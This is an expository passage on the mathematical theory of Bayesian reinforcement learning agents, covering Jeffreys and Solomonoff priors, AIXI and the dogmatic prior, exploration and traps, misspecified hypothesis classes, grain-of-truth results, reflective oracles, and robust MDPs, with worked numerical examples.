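In 1946 the statistician Harold Jeffreys proposed a rule that avoids this problem. It makes the prior density proportional to the square root of the Fisher information, which measures how well the data distinguish neighbouring values of a parameter. The result is the same whether the designer works with $p$ or $q$, but it depends on the planned experiment. If the number of pulls is fixed, the density is proportional to $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. If pulling continues until the first success, the density is proportional to $1/(p\sqrt{1-p})$, which favours bad arms so strongly that its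 total weight is infinite. A reinforcement learning agent decides what to try as it goes along, so there is no fixed experiment from which to calculate the prior.

### What no-free-lunch theorems rule out

With a finite list of environments, the designer can at least write down a uniform prior. Suppose an environment lasts $T$ steps and gives a reward of 0 or 1 at each step, depending on the agent's actions so far. If all such environments are equally likely, then after any history, half of the environments consistent with it give a reward of 1 for the next action and half give 0. Every policy therefore has an expected total reward of $T/2$, so every policy is Bayes-optimal and the agent's observations cannot help it choose better actions.

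This is a simple case of a no-free-lunch theorem. David Wolpert and William Macready published the best-known versions in the 1990s. All learning algorithms do equally well on unseen inputs when their performance is averaged uniformly over all functions from a finite set of inputs to a finite set of outputs. Therefore, no algorithm can outperform the others without some assumption about which functions are more likely.

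The theorems' result that all algorithms do equally well depends on a uniform prior, and it need not hold in the actual world or under other priors. The uniform prior is itself a strong assumption, because it makes the past irrelevant to the future. There are 1,048,576 sequences of 20 bits but only 1,023 programs shorter than 10 bits, so fewer than one sequence in a thousand has a description that short. An agent that considers all 20-bit sequences equally likely is therefore almost certain that it will find no simple pattern.

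Policies with the same average performance can also have different worst cases. With one step and two actions, a policy that always takes the first action and one that chooses by coin toss both earn 1/2 on average, but the worst-case regret is 1 for the first policy and 1/2 for the second.

### Solomonoff's universal prior

Solomonoff's proposal favours sequences with short descriptions. It uses a universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that can run any program. As Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, describes it, the method is Bayesian inference over the machine's inputs, with a prior weight of $2^{-\ell(p)}$ on an input $p$ of $\ell(p)$ bits. The probability that a sequence begins with $x$ is then

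$$P_U(x)=\sum_{p:\,U(p)\text{ begins with }x}2^{-\ell(p)}$$

where the sum counts each $p$ only up to the point at which the machine $U$ has printed $x$. This is the chance that $U$ prints $x$ when a series of fair coin tosses supplies its input. A 10-bit program has a weight of about one in a thousand, and a 20-bit program about one in a million.

The Kolmogorov complexity of a distribution $\mu$, written $K(\mu)$, is the length of the shortest program that computes it. Every computable distribution $\mu$ has a weight of at least about $2^{-K(\mu)}$, so by the bound in the previous section the total prediction error is at most about $K(\mu)\ln 2$ nats. For a sequence that follows a fixed rule, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) bounds the number of wrong guesses by about 1.4 times the length of any program that generates the sequence. If a 1,000-bit program generates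 the sequence, the predictor makes at most about 1,400 mistakes, however long the sequence continues.

The designer still has to choose the machine, which amounts to choosing a programming language. Suppose a translator of $c$ bits lets machine $V$ run programs written for $U$. Every program then becomes at most $c$ bits longer on $V$, so

$$P_V(x)\ge 2^{-c}\,P_U(x)$$

and the bound on mistakes rises by at most $1.4c$. A translator in the other direction gives a similar inequality. This is the invariance theorem applied to prediction. According to *Realism about the external world* (2026), theorists in the field therefore prove only results that hold for every universal machine. Leike cautions that the constant can be too large for any guarantee over a limited time that holds for all machines.

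Attempts to eliminate the choice have failed. Markus Müller tried in 2010 to weight machines by how easily other machines could simulate them, but the calculation has no stable solution. Young proves that averaging over all universal machines only produces the Solomonoff prior of another universal machine, and the weights in the average must still be chosen. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) suggests that everybody agree on one simple reference machine, which would keep the constants small. This is reasonable for prediction, although no computer can calculate the prior exactly.

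### AIXI

Marcus Hutter extended Solomonoff's method to agents in 2000. The programs now take the agent's actions as input and output its observations and rewards. Combining them gives the universal mixture

$$\xi(h)=\sum_\nu 2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(h)$$

where $h$ is a history and $\nu$ ranges over the computable environments. (Strictly, the class also includes environments whose probabilities a computer can only approximate from below.) AIXI is the policy that is Bayes-optimal for this mixture. It does not need the Markov property, and it can represent traps and environments that change over time. The class leaves out uncomputable environments, including any that contain AIXI itself.

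Hutter expected AIXI to be "universally optimal". *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still presents it as the upper limit of the Legg–Hutter intelligence score, an agent's average reward over all computable environments under the universal weights. AIXI has the highest score by definition because it maximizes that average. It is harder to tell whether AIXI would still do well if the weights came from a different machine.

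### The dogmatic prior

In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that AIXI has no invariance theorem. Given any computable policy $\pi$, such as "do nothing", their main construction produces a universal prior that makes AIXI follow that policy.

Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and values are scaled so that a reward of 1 forever is worth 1. Let $\nu$ be an environment that behaves exactly like the universal mixture $\xi$ as long as the agent follows $\pi$. If the agent ever takes a different action, $\nu$ pays 0 from then on. Now choose a small number $\varepsilon$ and form the new mixture

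$$\xi'=\tfrac12\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

The weights add up to less than 1, which the theory allows, and only their ratio affects the agent's choices. Every computable environment still has positive weight, so $\xi'$ is a universal mixture too.

While the agent follows $\pi$, the two components assign the same probability to everything it observes, so $\nu(h)=\xi(h)$. The posterior weight of $\nu$ is therefore

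$$\frac{\tfrac12\,\nu(h)}{\tfrac12\,\nu(h)+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi(h)}=\frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}$$

after any such history. It never falls, because the only observation that could count against $\nu$ is a reward after a deviation. Deviating is worth 0 under $\nu$ and at most 1 under $\xi$, so its expected value is at most

$$\frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}\cdot0+\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}\cdot1=\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}$$

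For $\varepsilon=0.01$ this is about 0.0099. As long as the agent expects more than 0.01 from following $\pi$, only the action $\pi$ prescribes is optimal.

For example, suppose the agent earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and $\pi$ gets every third bit right. AIXI with this prior keeps earning 1/3 per step on average, although random guessing would earn 1/2. The pessimistic bandit agent in the previous section tried the unknown arm when enough pulls remained, but making AIXI more patient does not help, because it expects the punishment to last forever.

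A small change of machine can be enough to produce this prior. Leike and Hutter calculate that the dogmatic machine needs at most $\lceil-\log_2\varepsilon\rceil$ extra bits to run programs for the original one, which is 7 bits for $\varepsilon=0.01$. In a pure prediction problem, 7 bits would raise the bound on the number of mistakes by only about ten. A predictor receives data that correct its mistakes, but an agent that never deviates from $\pi$ never observes what would happen if it did.

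The Legg–Hutter score therefore depends on the choice of machine. An AIXI built for one machine can score arbitrarily close to the minimum under another machine's weights, and a policy of "do nothing" can score arbitrarily close to the maximum. Requiring short translators in both directions between an acceptable machine and a reference machine would not solve this, because the designer must still choose the reference machine, and both translators can be short even for a machine that favours a simple policy such as "do nothing". *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still cites the dogmatic prior as a notable example of how AIXI can fail to converge to optimal behaviour.

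### When every policy is optimal

Another of their constructions, the indifference prior, makes AIXI indifferent between all policies if it cares only about its first $m$ steps. Suppose there are two actions, 0 and 1. The machine that defines the prior reads $m$ random bits before the rest of the program and uses them to decide which of the agent's actions to reverse. The environment then receives a random sequence of actions whatever the agent does, so every policy has the same expected reward and is Bayes-optimal, as with the uniform prior over reward sequences. This machine is easier to dismiss as unnatural, because all its programs are longer than $m$ bits and it must be rebuilt if the agent's lifetime increases.

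Pareto optimality requires only that no other policy dominate the agent's. It can be defined without a prior, but Leike and Hutter proved that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, so it gives a designer no way to choose among them. Hutter had earlier proved the result for AIXI. To see why it holds for any policy $\pi$, suppose some policy $\tilde\pi$ did at least as well as $\pi$ everywhere and better somewhere. The two policies must choose different actions after some history that both can reach. Consider an environment that reproduces this history, then gives reward 1 forever if the agent takes the action that $\pi$ prescribes and 0 forever otherwise. It is computable because a program needs to store only a finite history and one action. In this environment $\pi$ does better, so $\tilde\pi$ does not dominate it.

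In the door example, tossing a coin was dominated because there were only two possible worlds. When the class includes all computable environments, some environment rewards even the most foolish choice.

### Adding exploration

The dogmatic prior is an extreme case, but Laurent Orseau had already shown that ordinary universal priors have a related problem. His result concerns asymptotic optimality. A policy $\pi$ is asymptotically optimal in a class of environments if, for every environment $\mu$ in the class,

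$$V^*_\mu(h_t)-V^\pi_\mu(h_t)\to0$$

as the history $h_t$ grows. Here $V^\pi_\mu(h_t)$ is the scaled value of following $\pi$ from that point on. The strong version requires convergence with probability 1. In weaker versions, only the expected difference or the average difference over time has to vanish. All of them compare the agent with the best it can still do, so they ignore what it has already lost.

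No Bayes-optimal agent is asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. In Leike's version of the proof, one action gives a reward of 1/2 and another leads into a corridor of zero rewards, so long that the agent gives almost no weight to rewards after it. If the agent kept entering the corridor forever, it would learn that doing so is worth almost nothing. It would also still give the true environment at least its prior weight, and the safe action is worth 1/2 there, so at some point the agent must stop exploring. Another computable environment is identical up to that point but gives a reward of 1 for exploring afterwards. In that environment, the agent receives 1/2 forever and never discovers the change. Orseau called this the "good enough effect".

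A smaller class of environments can avoid the problem. If the class contains only finite MDPs in which the agent can get from any state to any other, and the agent looks further and further ahead as time passes, the Bayes-optimal policy is asymptotically optimal whatever the prior weights.

Otherwise, the agent has to explore more than is optimal under its prior. Tor Lattimore's algorithm BayesExp compares the information it expects to gain from exploring with a threshold that slowly falls to zero. If the expected gain is above the threshold, it explores for roughly its planning horizon, which is how far ahead rewards still matter after discounting. If not, it takes the Bayes-optimal action. When the prior has finite entropy, there is only a finite amount to learn, so exploration becomes rare. The average shortfall goes to zero in every computable environment, provided that the planning horizon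 does not grow too fast.

Thompson sampling also works if the agent follows each sampled environment's optimal policy for long enough before sampling another. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) proves that the agent's expected shortfall goes to zero in any countable class that contains the true environment. If the agent can also recover from its mistakes, and its discounting meets mild conditions, its regret grows more slowly than time.

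Achieving these guarantees can mean losing a lot of reward in the short run. In an example from Leike, one arm gives a reward of 0.99, exactly one of 100 other arms gives 1, and the rest give nothing. With 100 pulls and no information about which arm is best, the Bayes-optimal agent pulls the 0.99 arm every time and gets 1 less than it would have by always pulling the best arm. Thompson sampling tries the other arms until it finds the best one and gets about 50 less.

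### The danger of trying everything

In an environment with traps, the consequences can be much worse. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves that a strongly asymptotically optimal agent eventually either causes any given event or loses the ability to cause it. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent is eventually destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1.

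The proof assumes that nothing the agent can do in the true environment leads to nearly maximal reward forever. Suppose the agent tries some course of action only $n$ times, although the opportunity keeps recurring. Some computable environment matches everything the agent has seen but gives the maximum reward forever after one more try. An asymptotically optimal agent has to do well in that environment too, so it cannot stop at $n$ tries, whatever $n$ is. If each try carries a 0.1% risk of destruction, the chance of surviving 5,000 tries is about 0.7%, and the chance of surviving endless tries is zero. A slightly weaker result covers agents whose shortfall vanishes only on average.

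The dogmatic prior gives too much weight to the possibility that an untried action leads to permanent punishment. Asymptotic optimality has the opposite bias, because an agent that falls into a trap still meets the standard, while one that misses a permanent reward never does.

Cohen and colleagues therefore think AIXI can reasonably stop exploring. They illustrate this with an agent that can take a safe reward of 0.5 or try an action that gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent assigns a probability of 1/2 to that step never coming, and its discount factor is 0.9. Trying the action once at the start raises the expected value from 0.5 to at least 0.5875. But if the action still gives 0 at step 100, trying it again would lower the expected value to at most 0.455. The Bayes-optimal agent then stops trying the action, even though it might start giving 1 later.

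As an alternative, they propose an agent called Mentee, which lets a mentor choose its exploratory actions. In the limit it does at least as well as the mentor, and it defers to the mentor less and less often. This is a weaker guarantee than asymptotic optimality, and the mentor has to know which experiments to avoid.

### Missing probability

The probabilities that Solomonoff's prior gives to the possible next symbols add up to less than 1, because some programs print a few symbols and then run forever without printing another. No algorithm can identify all of these programs, so the prior has to include them. Theorists call such a function a semimeasure and the missing amount the semimeasure loss. In AIXI, they often interpret this loss as the chance that the agent dies.

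Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, propose interpreting it as ignorance instead. Under this interpretation, the agent does not know how to divide the missing probability among the possible continuations, so it considers every way of doing so. The result is a credal set containing every probability distribution that gives each event at least as much probability as the semimeasure $\nu$ does. To evaluate a non-negative payoff $f$, they use the Choquet integral

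$$\oint f\,d\nu=\int_0^\infty \nu(f\ge b)\,db$$

which adds up, over all levels $b$, the probability that the payoff reaches at least $b$. For the semimeasures they consider, this equals the lowest expected payoff over the credal set, so an agent that maximizes it follows a maximin rule.

Suppose the next observation pays 1 with probability 0.5 and pays 0.4 with probability 0.3, no other payoff is possible, and the remaining probability of 0.2 is missing. If the missing probability means death with no further reward, the expected payoff is 0.62. The Choquet integral instead uses the fact that the payoff is certain to be at least 0.4 and has a probability of at least 0.5 of being 1, which gives $0.4\times1+0.6\times0.5=0.70$. Normalization scales the known probabilities up so that they sum to 1, which gives 0.775.

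Whether the missing probability is interpreted as death or ignorance can change which policy is best. In an environment that Wyeth and Hutter call "perilous", action 1 gives a reward of 1, while action 2 gives a reward of 2 but has a 1/2 chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. With a reward at step $t$ discounted by $2^{-t}$, always taking action 1 has value 1. Always taking action 2 has value 2/3 if the missing probability means death. If it means ignorance, the value rises to 4/3, because even the worst continuation gives the lowest possible reward, 1, at every step.

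If rewards are never negative and 0 is a possible reward, the two interpretations give every policy the same value, because the worst continuation gives zero reward, as death does. For more general goals, the Choquet integral has a computational advantage. If a computer can approximate a continuous, non-negative utility function from below, it can also approximate the integral from below, but it cannot always do so for expected utility under the death interpretation. Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge, however, that treating the missing probability as ignorance does not by itself justify assuming the worst.

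This approach also does not remove the dependence on the machine. The credal set covers only the missing probability, and the machine still determines the rest. When rewards range from 0 to 1, AIXI's values do not change, so the dogmatic prior still makes it follow the chosen policy.

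## When the true environment is outside the hypothesis class

AIXI's hypothesis class includes every computable environment, but no computer can run AIXI. An agent that can run needs a narrower class, which may not include the true environment. If it doesn't, every hypothesis is wrong, but Bayes' rule still moves weight toward whichever ones predicted the data best.

### What the agent comes to believe

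Suppose the observations are independent draws from a distribution $P$, and each hypothesis $\theta$ predicts a distribution $Q_\theta$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth to a hypothesis is

$$D(P\|Q_\theta)=\sum_y P(y)\ln\frac{P(y)}{Q_\theta(y)}$$

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved that, under certain conditions, the posterior concentrates on the hypotheses with the smallest divergence. To see why, compare two hypotheses. Each observation $y$ changes the logarithm of the odds between them by $\ln\frac{Q_1(y)}{Q_2(y)}$, and the average change is

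$$\mathbb{E}_P\Big[\ln\frac{Q_1(y)}{Q_2(y)}\Big]=D(P\|Q_2)-D(P\|Q_1)$$

If the first hypothesis is closer to the truth, this is positive and the odds in its favour grow exponentially.

The result is often harmless. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) shows that a Bayesian regression can recover the right relationship even if it wrongly assumes normally distributed errors. In very large classes, the theorem needs extra conditions. *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) gives examples where the usual requirement, that the prior put some weight near the closest distribution, is not enough.

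Berk also showed that the posterior need not converge if several hypotheses are equally close to the truth. Suppose a coin is fair, but the agent considers only a 40% and a 60% chance of heads. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 60% by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. The log-odds therefore follow a random walk that keeps crossing zero forever. After 10,000 flips, there is a 91% chance that the agent gives one hypothesis more than 99% of the weight, although neither fits the data better in the long run.

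With a continuum of hypotheses, the posterior can concentrate on one of several explanations that fit equally well. Jin's *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (2026) gives the example of a worker trying to explain an unsuccessful career. Either the worker has no ability, in which case circumstances make no difference, or the worker has some ability and circumstances cancel it exactly. The second explanation requires two coincidences and the first only one, so fewer of the hypotheses near the second fit almost as well. Jin proves that the worker comes to believe the first, starting from any smooth prior that is positive everywhere. The worker's hypothesis class contains the truth in this example, but the theorem also covers classes that do not.

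### The best predictor can give the worse advice

Divergence measures how well a hypothesis predicts everything the agent observes, including details that have no effect on its reward. Suppose one arm of a slot machine always pays 0.5. The other pays 1 with probability 0.4, and a light on the machine independently comes on with probability 0.9. In every round the agent sees the light and learns whether the second arm would have paid, even if it pulled the first arm. It considers two hypotheses:

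| | Chance that the second arm pays | Chance that the light comes on | Divergence from the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Hypothesis A | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.081 |
| Hypothesis B | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.368 |

Hypothesis A is wrong about the payments, and B is wrong about the light. A is closer to the truth, so if both start with equal weight, the odds in its favour typically pass a billion to one within 100 rounds. The agent then pulls the second arm forever and loses 0.1 per round. The agent keeps seeing the arm pay only 40% of the time, but B, its only other hypothesis, predicts the light much worse than A does.

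Observing the light made the agent's decision worse. Had the agent ignored it, it would have compared the hypotheses on payments alone, settled on B, and chosen the better arm.

### When actions change which hypothesis fits best

Berk's theorem assumes that the agent's actions do not affect its data. Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, extend it to agents whose actions do. If $\sigma(a)$ is the share of past steps in which the agent took action $a$, the posterior eventually concentrates near the hypotheses that minimize

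$$\sum_a \sigma(a)\,D\big(P(\cdot|a)\,\|\,Q_\theta(\cdot|a)\big)$$

The best-fitting hypothesis thus depends on what the agent has been doing, and what the agent does next depends on that hypothesis. The economist Yaw Nyarko showed in 1991 that this can make an agent change its actions forever. A small example has three arms, each of which pays 1 or nothing except the third, which pays a fixed amount the agent knows:

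| | Left arm | Right arm | Third arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Hypothesis 2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Truth | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

When the agent pulls the left arm, the results support hypothesis 1, under which the right arm is better. When it switches to the right arm, the results support hypothesis 2, under which the left arm is better. Whatever weights the agent gives the two hypotheses, it expects at least 0.65 from one of these arms, so it never pulls the third and earns 0.5 per pull forever instead of 0.6.

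If the agent always pulls the arm with the higher expected payment, it never settles on one arm, but it ends up pulling each of the two about half the time. Esponda and colleagues found the same pattern in some examples from earlier work, including Nyarko's. They also give examples in which even the frequencies keep changing.

### Two coin sequences

Two examples from Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, show how much the damage depends on the environment. An agent watches a sequence of coin flips and assumes that they are independent, with a fixed chance of heads. It starts with a uniform prior over that chance. After $h$ heads in $N$ flips, it gives the next flip a probability of heads equal to

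$$\frac{h+1}{N+2}$$

This is Laplace's rule of succession.

Suppose the flips actually alternate between heads and tails. As with the alternating slot machine in the first section, the estimate approaches 1/2. If somebody offers a dollar for every head in the next 100 flips, the agent correctly values the offer at about 50 dollars. But it never learns the pattern, so it cannot profit from bets on single flips, even though knowing the pattern would let it win every one.

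Now suppose the flips come in blocks of doubling length: one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. At the end of each block, the agent gives a probability of about 2/3 to the side that will not appear in the next block.

| Block just ended | Flips so far | Heads so far | Estimated chance of heads | Next block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 head | 1 | 1 | 0.667 | 2 tails |
| 2 tails | 3 | 1 | 0.400 | 4 heads |
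| 4 heads | 7 | 5 | 0.667 | 8 tails |
| 8 tails | 15 | 5 | 0.353 | 16 heads |
| 16 heads | 31 | 21 | 0.667 | 32 tails |
| 32 tails | 63 | 21 | 0.338 | 64 heads |

The estimate never converges, because the share of heads keeps swinging between about 1/3 and 2/3, but the agent keeps growing more confident. After 20 blocks, or about a million flips, the standard deviation of its posterior is only 0.0005, yet its estimate moves by about 1/3 by the end of the next block.

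How much this reduces the agent's reward depends on the decisions it faces. If it has to choose a side before each block and bet on that side for the whole block, it loses every flip after the first block. If it can choose again before each flip, it is wrong only for about the first third of each block.

A slightly richer hypothesis class would solve the problem, but the designer has to think of the extra hypothesis in advance. An agent that also considered that each flip usually repeats the previous one would soon be wrong only at the start of each block, or about 20 times in the first million flips.

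### Why the truth is likely to be missing

Kosoy argues that no designer can do this for the real world. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Kosoy pointed out that an agent has to compute the predictions of all its hypotheses, so each one must be simpler to compute than the agent itself. The agent is therefore "too big to fit into its own hypothesis space". Gelb calls this limitation irreflexivity. It matters whenever the environment contains other agents at least as complex as the agent, or contains the agent itself, for example because the agent can modify its own program.

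A second-order prior does not help, because averaging many computable hypotheses with computable weights gives another computable distribution. The agent is still certain that the world is no more complex than its own calculations. An agent can sometimes do well without the true hypothesis if the environment settles into stable long-run frequencies, which the doubling blocks do not. Kosoy thinks this condition is unrealistic outside special cases.

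In prediction, every computable Bayesian agent assigns zero prior weight to some computable environment. One such environment runs a copy of the agent and always produces whichever bit the copy considers less likely. It is computable because it needs little more than the agent's own program. The agent gives the actual next bit a probability of at most 1/2, so the divergence between the truth and its prediction is at least $\ln 2$, or 0.693 nats, at every step. If the agent gave this environment a positive prior weight $w$, the bound in the section on badly weighted priors would limit the total divergence to $\ln(1/w)$. The total eventually exceeds any such limit, so the weight must be zero.

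### Players who try to predict each other

Other agents can create the same problem without trying to. Suppose two players, Alice and Bob, repeatedly play a known game and see each other's actions. Each has a prior over the other's policies, which game theorists call strategies. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that if each player's prior gives positive weight to the policy the other actually uses, and both maximize expected discounted reward, their play eventually comes close to a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player could gain by switching policy alone. The proof relies on merging of opinions, by which each player learns to predict the other.

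The condition is hard to satisfy because Bob's policy is the best response to his beliefs about Alice. The players therefore need a class of policies that contains the best responses to beliefs about policies in that class. The grain-of-truth problem is to find such a class that is reasonably large.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives a small class of policies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player earns more by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Each policy cooperates until step $t$ or until the other player defects, and then defects forever. $t$ can be infinite, in which case the policy defects only after the other player does. The best response to any beliefs about these policies is itself in the class. But if the class also includes tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move,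 the best response may be outside it.

John Nachbar proved in 1997 and 2005 that, for many repeated games, no hypothesis class can meet several reasonable conditions at once. In matching pennies, for example, Alice and Bob each choose a side of a coin, and Alice wins if the sides match. Suppose Alice uses a deterministic policy. A policy for Bob that computes Alice's next move and plays the opposite is hardly more complicated than hers, so any class that allows simple changes such as swapping the two sides should contain it. Alice loses every round against this policy, although she would win every round if she had learned to predict it.

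The players could avoid this problem by choosing at random, but a Bayesian player has a reason to randomize only when both actions have exactly the same expected reward. Dean Foster and Peyton Young showed in 2001 that adding tiny random amounts to the rewards almost certainly removes such ties, and the players then cannot learn to predict each other.

### Reflective oracles

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) introduced a device that lets programs reason about one another without an infinite regress. In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary component that answers questions a program may be unable to compute. A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "does program $T$ output 1 with probability greater than $p$?", where $T$ may itself consult the oracle. If $T$ always produces an output, the oracle must answer yes when the probability is above $p$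 and no when it is below. If the probability is exactly $p$, the oracle may answer at random.

That freedom resolves the liar paradox. Suppose a program queries the oracle on whether the program is more likely to output 1 than 0, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle returns yes with probability $a$, the program outputs 1 with probability $1-a$. If $1-a$ were above 1/2, the oracle would always have to return yes, so $1-a$ would be 0. If $1-a$ were below 1/2, the oracle would always have to return no, so $1-a$ would be 1. The only consistent value is therefore $a=1/2$.

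Leike and colleagues used reflective oracles to construct a class that contains every computable policy and the best responses to a wide range of beliefs about the class. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) completed the proof that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applies to this class. In matching pennies, if the players care very little about future rewards, they eventually choose each side about half the time. A Bayesian player has no reason to randomize when the two sides have equal expected reward, so the randomness comes from the oracle.

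Nachbar's theorem does not rule this out. It requires the class to contain, for every randomized policy, a deterministic policy whose actions the randomized one always takes with at least some minimum probability, and the new class does not meet this condition. Foster and Young's argument also fails, because the class is countable and cannot accommodate arbitrary random changes to the rewards. The oracle also affects the players' beliefs enough to make the two expected rewards exactly equal.

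A grain of truth does not remove the problems of exploration. If the players also have to learn the game, Bayes-optimal players may avoid actions they wrongly consider dangerous and never learn to play well. If both use Thompson sampling instead, the probability that each player's policy is an approximate best response approaches 1.

No computer can evaluate a reflective oracle exactly. A program can produce a series of answers that converge to the right ones, but it cannot determine when they are close enough. The players must also share an oracle, since there are many that resolve the ambiguous cases differently. Wyeth and colleagues find this assumption hard to justify, except perhaps for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind. Kosoy and Pathak still describe finding a general and natural class as an open problem.

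*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* uses the same approach for agents that also predict themselves. An ordinary Bayesian agent has beliefs about its environment and treats its own policy as separate. In this framework, the agent's hypotheses describe whole universes and predict both its actions and its observations. The prior favours simple universes, so it gives more weight to those whose agents resemble one another, because they take less information to describe.

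An agent can therefore treat its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do. In a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself, it can conclude that the copy will probably cooperate if it does, so it cooperates. Standard game theory recommends defecting, because one player's choice does not cause the other's. If their priors contain a grain of truth, these agents converge toward policies that are each nearly a best response to the agent's own beliefs, including its beliefs about such similarities. These policies need not form a Nash equilibrium.

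### A bet against a predictor

Gelb describes a game in which Bob can lose money depending on what he takes his actions to be evidence for. The game has two yes-or-no questions, A and B, whose answers are independent and equally likely to be yes or no. A predictor called Omega knows both answers and how Bob would bet on each question. Omega asks him one of the two questions, and he can bet on yes, bet on no, or refuse to bet. A correct bet wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1.

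Bob thinks that a bet has a 1/2 chance of winning and is therefore worth 0.05 dollars. But Omega asks a question that Bob will get wrong whenever there is one. Bob wins only if both of his planned answers are right, which has a probability of 1/4, so the expected payoff is

$$0.25\times1.1-0.75\times1=-0.475$$

Gelb calls this a Dutch book, but it is not one in the sense used earlier, because Bob still wins a quarter of the rounds and Omega knows the answers while Bob does not. Losing to a better-informed opponent is not by itself irrational; the problem is that Bob keeps accepting the bet.

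Bob wrongly assumes that the question and its answer are independent of how Bob would bet. As long as Bob believes this, no other change of belief will make Bob refuse to bet. Whatever the question, Bob considers one of the two answers at least 50% likely, so the best bet always seems to be worth at least 0.05 dollars. If Bob suspects that Omega prefers questions whose answer is no, for example, Bob will bet on no and expect to do even better.

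To refuse, Bob has to consider it possible that his chances of winning with yes and with no add up to less than 1. Gelb describes this as giving up a normal causality assumption, but it is enough that Bob's way of betting affects which question Omega asks. He does not have to believe that a bet changes the answer. If Omega chooses at random when both questions would serve equally well, each chance is 1/4.

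Playing repeatedly does not help if Bob keeps the original assumption. When Bob bets on yes, Omega asks questions whose answers are mostly no. Once Bob learns to bet on no, Omega switches to questions whose answers are mostly yes. Bob is in the same position as the agent that kept switching between the left and right arms, with an expected loss of 475 dollars over 1,000 rounds.

A richer hypothesis class helps against this predictor. Suppose Bob gives 1% of the prior weight to the hypothesis that any bet wins only a quarter of the time, and the rest to the hypothesis that bets win half the time. Bob should refuse to bet once the weight on the first hypothesis passes 9.5%, which takes about 20 rounds and costs him 9 or 10 dollars on average. With only one round, Bob cannot learn, so his decision depends entirely on the prior.

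In the AXRP interview, Kosoy argues that an environment containing a predictor of the agent must lie outside the agent's hypothesis class. In this example, a simple hypothesis about winning and losing is enough, so the agent may not need to describe the predictor to respond well. Such a hypothesis does not protect against every predictor, because a predictor that computes the agent's beliefs can adapt to whatever the class contains.

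Bob could also toss a coin after hearing the question. If Omega cannot predict the coin, Bob wins half the time and gains $0.05 per round on average. Under his original beliefs, Bob may do this but has no reason to prefer it. Gelb's own solution is an infra-Bayesian agent, whose hypotheses are sets of distributions. This agent refuses to bet because every bet has a negative expected payoff in the worst case.

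### Whether learning requires simulation

In a comment under Gelb's post, Vinayak Pathak questioned whether irreflexivity is an obstacle to learning. In Pathak's example, an unknown function assigns a number to every network of points and links. The learner knows that the function gives either the size of the largest group of points that are all linked to one another or the size of the largest group with no links between them. No known efficient algorithm can compute either number for every network, so an efficient learner cannot simulate either hypothesis.

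The learner can nevertheless find out which hypothesis is correct with one test, by asking for the number assigned to a network of $n > 1$ points in which every pair is linked. The first hypothesis predicts $n$ and the second predicts 1. Pathak concluded that the difficulty of learning must depend on the hypothesis class as a whole, not on how hard each hypothesis is to compute.

Kosoy replied that this was true but "mostly immaterial", because such cases are rare outside contrived examples. A useful hypothesis class would have to be possible to specify in practice and feasible to learn, and it would have to contain an exact description of the real universe. Kosoy thinks it extremely implausible that any class meets all three conditions. The designer needs a learning agent because there is much they do not know or cannot write down, so the class has to be very broad.

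Pathak's example shows that a learner can identify a hypothesis it cannot simulate, but identifying it may not be enough to act on it. If the reward depended on predicting the numbers for other large networks, the learner would know the right rule and still be unable to apply it. Kosoy's reply is a judgment about which classes designers can build, not a proof. It also concerns exact descriptions, and the alternating coin shows that an agent can make some decisions well without an exact description.

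## Planning against a set of possible environments

An agent that cannot justify any exact description of its environment may still know some limits on it. For example, it might know that a machine running at full speed breaks down on between 10% and 30% of days, but have no reason to think one figure in that range more likely than another. It can then plan using the whole range, without a prior over it.

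A robust MDP has the usual states, actions and rewards, but it has a set $\mathcal P$ of possible transition probabilities in place of a single table $P$. Researchers call $\mathcal P$ the uncertainty set. It is a hypothesis class without weights, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest guaranteed value:

$$\max_\pi\min_{P\in\mathcal P}V^\pi_P$$

Here $V^\pi_P$ is the expected discounted reward of policy $\pi$ when the transition probabilities are $P$. This is the maximin rule from the discussion of Ellsberg's urn, applied to whole policies. The model dates from 1973, but most of the research followed two 2005 papers, one by Iyengar and one by Nilim and El Ghaoui, which showed how to solve such problems by dynamic programming. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) gives a unified account of the theory.

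### A robust backup

Suppose the machine works as follows, with a discount factor of 0.9 per day:

| State | Action | Reward | Chance of changing state |
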